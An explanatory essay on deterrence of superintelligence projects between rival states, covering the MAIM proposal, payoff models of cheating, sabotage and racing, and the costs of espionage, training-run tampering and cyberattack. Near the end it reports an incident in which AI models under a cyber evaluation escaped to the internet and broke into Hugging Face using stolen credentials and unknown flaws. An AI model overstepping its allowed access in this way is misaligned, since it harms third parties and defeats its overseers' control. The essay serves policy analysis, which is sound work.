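# Whether AI deterrence between rival states leads to cooperation or to racing

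## The proposal to deter AI development by threatening sabotage

AI deterrence is one state's effort to discourage another from building dangerous or dominant AI by threatening to stop or punish the attempt. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems. They named the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction" (MAD). Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Sabotage here means any deliberate disruption, from tampering and cyberattack to military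 strikes.

The threat concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but the proposal assumes that somebody could and that governments will come to see a rival's attempt as a danger to their own survival.

### Why a state might fear a rival's project

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state's AI project makes its rivals less safe whether or not the state keeps control of the system. If the project succeeds and the state keeps control, it would have a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals. If it loses control, the system would endanger every state, including the one that built it.

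Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could gain a decisive advantage through weapons research. It could develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. Their argument depends less on any single weapon than on how quickly new ones would arrive. They also think assurances of peaceful intent would not help much, since Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for good ends.

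Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI capability. Hendrycks and Khoja respond by describing what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research entirely, each generation designs the next, and a lead of a few months grows into one that nobody can close. The two sides disagree about whether leads compound. If fully automated research speeds up progress only modestly, the follower catches up as followers do now, and there is much less reason to fear domination.

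A recursion is also when loss of control looks most likely, since humans would supervise little of the work. Evidence that a project is safe and controllable should calm a state that worries about runaway AI, but it would alarm a state that worries about domination, because that state fears a superintelligence that obeys its owner.

### Compute, and who has it

A threat of sabotage needs a target, and AI development provides one in compute, the computing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 held 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that by November 2026 the largest site had a capacity of about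 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a project must keep building to stay at the frontier.

Large AI data centres are hard to conceal. Epoch's analysts work from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Their entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates when individual buildings at a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia went into service. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that such images could help check compliance with future AI agreements. The sites are also fixed in place. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and that the chip supply chain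 is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years.

Hendrycks and colleagues liken compute to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to make a nuclear weapon. Both are scarce physical ingredients that outsiders can count and control. The comparison is limited because chips also do ordinary commercial work and a data centre can run many jobs at once, so a photograph of the roof reveals little about what is running inside. Epoch AI also warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and can add up to a significant total.

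The United States has by far the most AI compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) looks instead at who owns the compute. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70%.

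That 5% leaves out smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggling may be large. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers physically moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Rented foreign capacity would be in addition to this.

The gap also appears at individual sites. Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the American site that Epoch AI ranks first by that measure, but about 18% of its power capacity (170 megawatts against 946). If those estimates are roughly right, a Chinese project limited to domestic chips would need well over twice as much electricity as an American one with the same computing capacity, which would make it harder to hide.

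States that cannot compete in AI development can still take part in deterrence, because wrecking a data centre takes far fewer resources than building a rival one. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia as a state with a weak domestic AI programme that might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

### The argument and its two claims

With those pieces in place, the argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* goes as follows.

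1. A state that builds superintelligence either dominates its rivals or loses control of the system, and its rivals suffer in both cases.
2. Those rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it is complete.
3. They also have the means, because AI projects depend on large, fixed and poorly secured facilities. The means form a ladder that starts with espionage and quiet tampering and ends with missiles.
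4. Each state knows that the others have both the reason and the means, so it expects them to sabotage any bid for dominance.
5. A state that expects its bid to fail has little reason to make one.

Hendrycks and colleagues draw two claims from this, and a reader can accept one without the other.

The first is the descriptive claim that states will engage in mutual sabotage by default, without a treaty or declared doctrine, because the incentives point that way. In the paper, the three authors hold that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. In an essay for TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they were more cautious and expected that it "will become the default regime" as nations wake up to the possibility. If MAIM already exists, the way governments behave now should show it, whereas a forecast doesn't require that evidence yet. It is easier to establish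 that states can sabotage a project than that they deter each other, because deterrence also requires the other side to believe that the attack would come.

The second, normative claim is that since states will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, they should turn that temptation into a stable arrangement. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend measures to reduce the risks of unplanned sabotage. States should tell one another how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build data centres away from cities, so that a strike on one would not also hit civilians. Inspections would make states less likely to attack a harmless project out of fear. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their projects against attack where a rival could interpret the hardening as preparation for a bid. They also propose treating the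 start of intelligence recursion as a red line that would justify a response.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM as an alternative to three other strategies: leaving developers alone, agreeing on a moratorium, or racing to a monopoly on superintelligence. They explain in the paper's list of questions and answers that they are not calling for attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary moratorium without some way to detect and stop cheating. A bid for monopoly invites the sabotage that MAIM predicts. Deterrence is only one part of the strategy, alongside keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen the state's own economy and armed forces. A government that followed the advice would therefore keep competing, but would hold back from projects that could end the competition.

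Either claim could hold without the other. States might well be inclined to sabotage each other but find no way to make the situation stable, which would make the first claim true and the second bad advice. Or governments might ignore superintelligence for years, so that nothing like MAIM exists by default, while inspections and agreed red lines remain a good idea.

### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish two ways to deter. Deterrence by denial makes an attempt likely to fail, as when a burglar leaves a bank alone because he cannot open the vault. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty even if the attempt succeeds, such as a prison sentence for a burglar who gets the money.

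A little algebra shows what each does. Let *p* be the chance that a project survives to completion, *V* the value of success, *C* the cost of trying, and *K* the harm that rivals inflict in response. Leaving aside whatever the state could gain by holding back, an attempt is worth making when

*pV* > *C* + *K*.

Denial lowers *p*. Punishment raises *K*.

MAIM works mainly through denial, since its central threat is that rivals will not allow the project to finish. Under the formula, if a state values a decisive advantage at a thousand times what it spends on the attempt and expects no further punishment, the attempt is worth making as long as its chance of success is above one in a thousand. Sabotage would have to be almost certain to succeed to deter that state. An enormous prize gives rivals a motive for sabotage, but it also makes their target hard to deter. Iskander Rehman, a political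 scientist at the research institute RAND, and his colleagues raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state that halts its programme under threat loses the programme, which is about what it would lose if it went ahead and its rivals attacked.

The objection is strongest if a state risks losing only the project, but it will usually risk more. A strike on a data centre destroys chips that also earn money and serve the army, so denial involves some punishment too. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow that in dire circumstances states might threaten assets unrelated to AI, which is punishment in the ordinary sense. Restraint also has value if the rival is restrained too, because a state that gives up its own bid for dominance is then spared the rival's. That value belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality, and it raises the chance of success a state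 would need before it was tempted to try.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with MAD, which its name echoes. Under MAD, each state threatens to retaliate if attacked. Each keeps enough weapons safe, for instance in submarines, to destroy the other even after a first strike, so neither gains by striking first. Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

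Under MAIM, a government has to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence and act before it gets there, because a later response may be useless. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, can wait until an attack has happened, when there will be little doubt that it did. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. The time available to act is also disputed. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could run its course in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years.

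MAIM also differs from MAD in that it depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to attack, whereas MAD depends on weapons that can survive one. MAIM's proponents therefore advise against hardening AI projects. A state that buries or disperses its data centres weakens the arrangement, even if its motives are defensive.

Retaliation requires a government to know who attacked it, but MAIM does not, because the risk of sabotage can discourage an AI project even if nobody could trace the saboteur. MAIM's proponents also want it to last for a shorter time, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

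### Why the cost of stopping a hidden project matters

MAIM is easiest to enforce against an open project at a giant data centre. A state that wanted superintelligence despite the threat would therefore have a strong reason to hide its project from rivals, at secret sites or inside facilities with another declared use. To stop a hidden project, the rivals would have to find it, disrupt it, and then keep it from recovering. This would take money and intelligence work, and it would risk war.

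If sabotage is easy, restraint looks like the best choice for both sides. Either side's secret attempt to develop advanced AI would probably fail, so a state that holds back need not worry much about its rival's. An agreement would mostly write down what each already had reason to do.

If the cost of sabotage is high, a state may not find a rival's project in time or be able to afford to stop it. It may then race, hoping to finish first. Or it may bide its time, accepting restraint for now while preparing to resume development when its project would be harder to stop. Such a state could sign an agreement and comply for years while it trains researchers, stores chips and looks for methods that need fewer of them. Until it resumed development, its rivals would have trouble telling it apart from a state that had given up the project for good.

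## How the cost of sabotage changes a state's best choice

A state considering a hidden project has to weigh the gamble against what it already has. The inequality *pV* > *C* + *K* left out the value of holding back, but a slightly larger model can include it. The numbers below were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates.

### When a hidden project is worth starting

Suppose two states have agreed to hold back from superintelligence, and that life under the agreement is worth *S* to each of them. One state can break the agreement by starting a hidden project. If the project succeeds, the state gets *V*. If the rival stops it, the state returns to the agreement but pays a penalty *c* for wrecked equipment, sanctions and lost trust. Let *q* be the chance of success. Cheating pays when

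*qV* + (1 − *q*)(*S* − *c*) > *S*,

which rearranges to

*q* > *c* / (*V* − *S* + *c*).

With *V* = 100, *S* = 60 and *c* = 20, the threshold is 1/3, so the state cheats if it thinks the project has more than a one-in-three chance of success. Raising the penalty *c* to 60 raises the threshold to 0.6. Making the agreement more valuable also raises the threshold, to 0.5 if *S* is 80 and *c* stays at 20. A bigger prize lowers it, which is the same problem that denial has. If *V* is 1,000 and the other values are as in the first example, a chance of about 2% is enough for the state to cheat.

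To stop the project, the rival has to detect it, decide to act, and act in a way that works. If *d*, *a* and *w* are the chances of those three things, then

*q* = 1 − (*d* × *a* × *w*).

If each probability is 0.9, the rival stops the project 73% of the time, so *q* is 0.27. Restraint is the state's best choice because *q* is below 1/3. If the probability of detection drops to 0.7 and nothing else changes, *q* rises to 0.43 and restraint is no longer the best choice.

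Because the three chances multiply, a high value for one can't fully make up for a low value for another. Suppose the rival detects every project and acts 90% of the time, but its attacks work only 70% of the time. Then *q* is 0.37, and a state whose threshold is 1/3 still cheats. If all three chances are equal, each has to reach about 0.87 to deter that state. Raising the penalty to 60 lowers that requirement to about 0.74.

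The model assumes that any project nobody stops will succeed, but many would fail for technical reasons, and accounting for those failures would lower *q*. It also treats the three chances as independent, although a government with clear evidence is surely more willing to act on it.

The value of *S* also depends on the rival, because the agreement is worth 60 only to a state that believes the other side is keeping it. If suspicion lowers that value to 40, the threshold falls to 0.25, and a *q* of 0.27 is high enough to make cheating the better choice. The same two states with the same means of sabotage could therefore both hold back or both cheat, depending on what each believes about the other.

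### What sabotage has to achieve to be worth its cost

The chance that the rival acts depends on what it would gain by acting. Let *K* now stand for the cost of starting a campaign of sabotage, which includes the intelligence work, the first attack and the risk of retaliation. Let *k* be the cost of each year after that. It pays for sustained strikes, meaning repeated attacks that destroy new computing capacity as the other side builds it. If each year of delay is worth *b* to the saboteur, a campaign that holds the project back for *T* years is worth

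*bT* − *K* − *kT*.

This is positive only if *b* exceeds *k* and the delay is longer than *K* / (*b* − *k*).

If *b* = 10 and *K* = 15, the campaign has to delay the project by more than 2.5 years at *k* = 4 and by more than 7.5 years at *k* = 8. Doubling the yearly cost triples the required delay because the saboteur's net gain from each year of delay falls from 6 to 2. At *k* = 10, no delay is long enough. Whether real strikes could delay a project by even 2.5 years is an empirical question.

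This condition also affects the cheating state's choice. Suppose both sides expect that a campaign could delay a project by five years. The saboteur gains 15 from the campaign at *k* = 4 and loses 5 at *k* = 8. A state considering a hidden project can make the same calculation. If it concludes that its rival would no longer sabotage the project, *a* falls towards zero and *q* rises towards 1, even though the rival is as good at finding projects as before. A smaller fall in *a* can be enough to change the state's choice. If *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, *q* rises to about 0.6.

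The value of delay, *b*, is hard to estimate. A year is worth a lot to a saboteur that uses it to negotiate or build defences, but very little if the rival finishes a year later and nothing else has changed. Delay also complicates the cheating threshold, which was calculated as if a stopped project could never resume. If the state can resume in three years, it still has some chance of winning *V*, so its effective penalty is smaller than *c*.

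### Four combinations of costs

The cost of sabotage may differ between the two states and may change over time. Call the states A and B.

If each state can stop the other through low-cost sabotage, each faces a *q* of about 0.27 and holds back. Each also values restraint highly because the other is holding back too. This is the case in which deterrence supports cooperation, provided both states believe deterrence is working.

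When A can easily stop B but B cannot stop A, A has little to fear and goes ahead if *V* is worth more to it than *S*. B may hold back, but only because A coerces it, so the result is not cooperation. B's restraint is also less stable than it looks, because living beside an unrestrained A might be worth only 20 to B. With a penalty of 20, B's threshold would then be 0.2, and a *q* of 0.27 would justify a hidden project even though it would probably fail. Because B has less to lose, A has to stop B's projects more than 80% of the time or give B a large enough share of the gains that it prefers restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of Russia suggests that the coercing state need not be the stronger developer.

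If sabotage has a high cost for both states, neither expects the other to stop it from building superintelligence. Both race if they value winning more than mutual restraint. If they value mutual restraint more, because superintelligence looks too dangerous even for the state that owns it, both can hold back without the threat of sabotage. Either may still start building it, though, if it expects the other to.

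The cost of sabotage may also rise over time, perhaps because a project will need fewer chips or because states will get better at hiding and hardening sites. Under the original numbers, a hidden project started today is worth about 56 to the state, less than the 60 it gets from restraint. If *q* will rise to 0.6 in a few years, a project started then will be worth 76. The state then does best to show restraint now and start a project later, and its rival can foresee this. If sabotage is worthwhile for the rival now but won't be later, the rival has a reason to strike early, even while the state is keeping its word.

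### Promises that neither side can enforce

Even if the two states in that last case promised to behave, those promises could fail. War destroys things both sides want, so there is normally some settlement both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that rational states may still fight for two main reasons. They have private information they are tempted to misrepresent, or they face a commitment problem, in which neither can trust the other to keep a deal that both prefer to war.

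Fearon's most relevant example is preventive war. In his model, a rising state makes demands in each period, and a declining state either accepts them or fights. The rising state would like to promise not to demand more once it is stronger, but no higher authority can enforce that promise. The declining state therefore compares war now with a peace that will get steadily worse for it. Roughly, it attacks when the military power it expects to lose is too large relative to the cost of war.

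In an extreme case, a state might start a war that costs it nearly 40% of everything at stake. Suppose B has an even chance of winning a war today but will be at A's mercy next year. Let control of everything in dispute be worth 1 for one year and 10 for the whole future, discounted. If B gives way, it can at best keep everything for one more year, which is worth 1. If it fights, it can expect 5 (half of 10) minus the cost of the war. B therefore attacks if the war costs it less than 4.

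This changes the meaning of *S* in the simple model. An agreement worth 60 while the two sides are evenly matched may be worth much less once one gains an advantage, and both know this from the start. A side payment has the same problem, because a state with a decisive advantage could stop paying. Fearon also points out that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting later rather than giving way, it would not need to fight now. In the sabotage model, a believable promise to strike even at *k* = 8 would remove the reason to strike while *k* is still 4.

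Powell (2006) extended this work by showing that Fearon's different commitment problems share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. An intelligence recursion would cause such a shift if it worked as MAIM's proponents expect. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's argument to such a shift and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

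The size of the shift is uncertain, though. Fearon himself doubts that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, B would not be at A's mercy next year and would have less reason to fight now. The paper adds that unjustified fears could still make governments quick to use force in a crisis.

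Uncertainty about future power may reduce the danger of preventive war. Standard models assume that states know in advance how the balance of power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. In its model, commitment problems still cause war, but less often than the standard models predict. Governments are uncertain about where AI is heading, so a calculation that treats next year's balance as known probably overstates the pressure to strike.

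Private information causes a different problem. The sabotage model assumed that both states agree on *q*, but a state's best means of sabotage are likely to be secret, which makes it hard to correct a rival's mistake about them. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and Japan might have ruined its plans by explaining them. Similarly, a state with a hidden way into its rival's data centres can't reveal it without letting the rival repair the weakness. But if the state keeps quiet, the rival may overrate its chances and start a project that sabotage then stops, or that leads to war.

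### Striking at suspected projects

In Fearon's model of preventive war, the balance of power shifts on its own, as it might when one economy outgrows another. But a state chooses to start a superintelligence project. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study shifts caused by a state's decision to invest in its military, which they say account for most large and rapid changes in power. In their model, peace prevails if everyone would see such an investment, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it. If the investment may go undetected, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only once the buildup is complete. The rival knows this, and may strike without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

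The argument supports MAIM for open projects but complicates it for hidden ones. If detection is certain and the other two chances are 0.9, *q* is only 0.19 and nobody needs to carry out an attack. The rival has to decide how much evidence is enough to justify an attack when detection is imperfect.

The campaign model gives an answer. If *h* is the chance that a suspected project is real, a campaign pays when *h* × *bT* exceeds *K* + *kT*. At the earlier costs of *K* = 15 and *k* = 4, with a delay of five years, the saboteur needs to be at least 70% sure. If sabotage becomes much cheaper, say *K* = 5 and *k* = 1, it needs to be only 20% sure. Cheap sabotage therefore encourages attacks on weak evidence. (The sum leaves out whatever harm a mistaken attack does to the saboteur's own interests, which would raise the bar.)

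As deterrence reduces the number of hidden projects, a larger share of alarms about them are false. Suppose intelligence services raise an alarm for 70% of states with a hidden project and 10% of states without one. If one state in ten has a hidden project, about 44% of alarms are correct. If deterrence reduces that to one in fifty, 12.5% are correct.

Mistaken attacks also weaken the incentive to comply. If an innocent state has a chance *f* of suffering the same penalty as a cheat, the cheating threshold falls to

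*c*(1 − *f*) / (*V* − *S* + *c*).

With the original values and *f* = 0.3, the threshold drops from 0.33 to 0.23, so a state facing a *q* of 0.27 now does better to start the project it was wrongly accused of. When sabotage is cheap for both sides, it supports restraint only if each side can tell whether the other is cheating. Inspections could help, but governments may fear that inspectors will learn other secrets.

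### What formal models of AI races assume

Several researchers have modelled the choice between racing and holding back without giving states the option of sabotage. They ask whether the danger of superintelligence would restrain the states that might build it, and they reach nearly opposite answers.

The gloomiest comes from David Tan, a finance scholar. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that are both close to deploying a system. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability *π*. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a disaster *D*. The second state gets close to nothing even if all goes well. Setting its share of the prize at zero, the expected payoffs are

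- for deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for coming second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

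With a cost of 10 and an 80% chance of safety, a state prefers to deploy first once the prize is worth more than 12.5. If the disaster would cost each side 100, deployment doesn't break even until the prize is worth 37.5. If it would cost 1,000, the break-even value rises to 262.5, but the state still deploys once the prize is worth more than 12.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region between these two values but doesn't make a state less willing to deploy.

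In Tan's model, a state has more reason to race if it trusts its own system more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, going first is worth an extra *D* times the difference. With *D* at 1,000, that is 100, which may be more than the prize itself is worth. A government that trusts its own system more therefore races harder the more it worries about disaster.

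These results depend on the assumption that waiting does not make the disaster less likely, because the rival will deploy anyway. Tan draws the contrast with nuclear war, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so that a more destructive war does make it more cautious. Sabotage can change the assumption. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if the first state waits. The advantage of going first then becomes

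*πV* − *I* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster cancels only when *r* is 1. With a prize of 100, a disaster of 1,000, and the same cost and chance of safety as before, waiting is better if there is more than a 35% chance that the rival will not deploy. If the disaster is twice as large, a chance above 17.5% is enough. The extension is not Tan's, but it shows how a reliable way of stopping its rival might let a state act on its fear of the technology by waiting.

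Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. If the loser received a large enough share of the prize, states would have less reason to rush. In the same example, with the disaster set at 1,000, the loser's share would have to be about 49% for a state's best choice to match what is best for both. This raises another version of the commitment problem, since someone would have to make the winner share, and the prize would have made the winner too powerful for anyone to compel. Tan also expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race but to cause a sprint at the end, when a lagging state learns that its rival is about to finish.

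The result is more hopeful under the opposite assumption, that pausing does reduce the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares racing with a moratorium. A state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses to work on safety runs none and can still win later, though its chances fall if its rival races. Four things decide the outcome: how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence can be built, and how bad a loss of control would be compared with the value of a safe win.

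For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the formulas give two thresholds. If each state thinks that losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, both race. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less attractive when nobody knows whether there is a point at which the race is won.

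A wide lead produces a different result, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. A leader with a 95% chance of winning on equal terms does best to pause, whatever its rival does. The laggard keeps racing until it thinks a loss of control would be about 3.9 times as bad as winning would be good. With a careful leader and a desperate follower, this looks like the setting for a hidden project, and it is where cheap sabotage would make the most difference. However, the model leaves out verification and has each state choose only once, whereas a real government could sign a moratorium and later change its mind.

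*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing is self-defeating. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But a project that promised such an advantage would give rivals a reason to attack it, would be catastrophic if the superintelligence escaped control, and would hand enormous power to the few people who ran it. A state could avoid the danger of attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves.

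They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each prefers to race whatever the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but their argument only works if the racer gets it.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine, so they think even imperfect verification could support an agreement.

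The argument for cooperation depends mostly on the low payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would cooperate before cooperating itself. Above 10, no amount of trust would be enough. The payoff is low partly because rivals might attack the project, so the argument already assumes that sabotage is practical. If attacks on hidden projects became hopeless, racing alone would look better, and the argument would depend on the remaining dangers, loss of control and concentrated power, to keep the payoff low.

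Fearon gives another reason for caution. He discusses the stag hunt, a game of this kind, as an explanation for pre-emptive war, but finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the outcome they both prefer if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. If the United States and China struggle to agree on superintelligence, the more likely explanations are that one of them would rather win, or that neither can trust the other to keep its word as the balance of power changes.

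Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state races. Suppose the United States believes that it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It regards being at China's mercy as no better than losing control of a superintelligence. Building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, so the United States builds. If it could find and stop a Chinese project 73% of the time, as in the first example above, the risk of holding back would fall from 20% to about 5%. Restraint would then be safer for the United States, even if it trusted China no more than before.

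## Ways of disrupting an AI project and what they cost

In the campaign model, sabotage costs *K* to begin and *k* for each further year, and attacks succeed with probability *w*. All three values depend on the method. Hendrycks and colleagues list the methods from least to most severe: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical attack and wider hostilities. They expect a state to begin quietly and escalate only if it has to, and they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Whether they are right depends on how long the quieter methods can delay a project.

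### Espionage

Espionage needs access to a project's staff, communications or suppliers. It doesn't slow the project, but the other methods of disruption rely on it, because a saboteur has to know what to attack and when. Access can last for years if nobody notices it, although the information goes out of date quickly when the project changes its techniques every few months. Intelligence services can repeat espionage with new recruits or new ways in, and the victim often can't prove who was responsible. Governments routinely spy on each other and rarely treat it as grounds for war.

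Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can run the same system if they have enough chips. Hendrycks and colleagues class this theft as covert sabotage, although the original keeps working. A state that expects its rival to copy its best system has less to gain from finishing first. If theft reduced the prize, *V*, from 100 to 80 in the first cheating example, a hidden project would need a one in two chance of success to be worthwhile, up from one in three. But the thief also gets closer to superintelligence, so theft may discourage the leader while helping the follower to race.

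### Covert tampering

Covert sabotage is meant to look like bad luck. It requires an insider or lasting access to the project's systems, and enough knowledge of the training process to do harm that routine checks miss. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage harder to distinguish from an ordinary failure. They base the idea on Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment.

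The effect of tampering with a training run lasts until the project's engineers find the cause. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can go back to the last clean one. They may lose about as much training time as has passed since the tampering began, whether a week or four months, plus the time it takes to work out which copy is clean. Heavy damage is easier to notice, so a saboteur usually has to choose between a large effect that ends soon and a small one that lasts. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends tamper-proof backups and rehearsed returns to earlier models for AI systems that support military logistics. The same precautions would limit the damage to a training run.

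Tampering that nobody suspects can delay a project but can't deter one, because a government that blames its own engineers for a failed run will probably try again. Interfering with the training of a very capable system could also make its behaviour less predictable, which makes tampering risky for a saboteur that fears loss of control.

### Open cyberattack

An open cyberattack shuts down a data centre or its power supply. The victim can't miss the shutdown, but may need longer to establish who caused it. The attacker usually has to gain access well in advance. CSIS gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group whose lasting presence in communications, energy, transport and water systems looked like preparation for disruption in a crisis. Operators can often restore damaged software from backups, but if the attack breaks equipment, recovery depends on spare parts.

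A July 2026 CSIS exercise gives some idea of how long specialists expect such disruption to last, though it did not cover AI data centres. Members of two congressional committees defended American transport networks during an imagined Taiwan crisis against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent's attacks disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days. This was one game, and the duration came from its design rather than from measurement. Three days can matter a great deal to an army that is trying to deploy, but an AI project that takes years could absorb the loss, so a saboteur would have to attack repeatedly.

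### Why cyber sabotage loses force with use

When the defender discovers an attack, investigators work out how the attacker got in, and engineers fix the flaw. If the flaw was in a widely used product, its maker sends the fix to every customer, so the attacker may lose access to other targets too. The defender also learns that it is a target, and can move its most sensitive work to machines with no outside connection and let fewer people near them. Isolation slows research, which helps the saboteur, but the next attack will probably need an insider or a much more expensive way in.

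This can change whether a campaign is worth starting. With *b* = 10, *K* = 15 and *k* = 4, the campaign in the earlier model recovered its starting cost after 2.5 years. Suppose instead that the yearly cost starts at 4 and rises by 2 each year as the defender closes gaps. The saboteur's net gain is then 6 in the first year, 4 in the second, 2 in the third and nothing in the fourth. The total peaks at 12, below the starting cost of 15. If the campaign cost only 5 to start, it would be worth running for about three years. Cyber sabotage therefore looks better suited to delaying a project for a limited time than to holding it back indefinitely. A saboteur has reason to save its best tool for when its rival is closest to success, but a routine software update might close the gap it relies on first.

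Some methods stay effective for longer. Defenders can't repair tampering they haven't discovered, and no update makes employees immune to bribery or threats. An attacker can also look for a different weakness. In the CSIS game, the American players protected the main transport sites, and the agent then targeted the software and contractors that connected them. Later it attacked the data that logistics planners used to make decisions.

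The scoring rule helps explain why the defenders struggled. Each side spread tokens over ten targets and won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. A defender with 30 tokens, for example, could put three on every target, and an attacker would then need only six to win any one of them. An AI project has less to protect than a national transport system, but it still depends on suppliers, contractors and power companies whose security it doesn't control.

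### How AI changes cyberattack and defence

AI could slow the loss of force by making new weaknesses cheaper to find. CSIS describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models undergoing a cyber evaluation gained access to the internet. In pursuit of their test objective, they combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Finding unknown flaws has traditionally required scarce, expensive specialists. If AI agents can do it routinely, an attacker can replace a lost way in more cheaply, and *k* might stay near 4 instead of rising each year. The break-in doesn't show that the same methods would work against a frontier project's internal systems, which should be much less open than a public platform.

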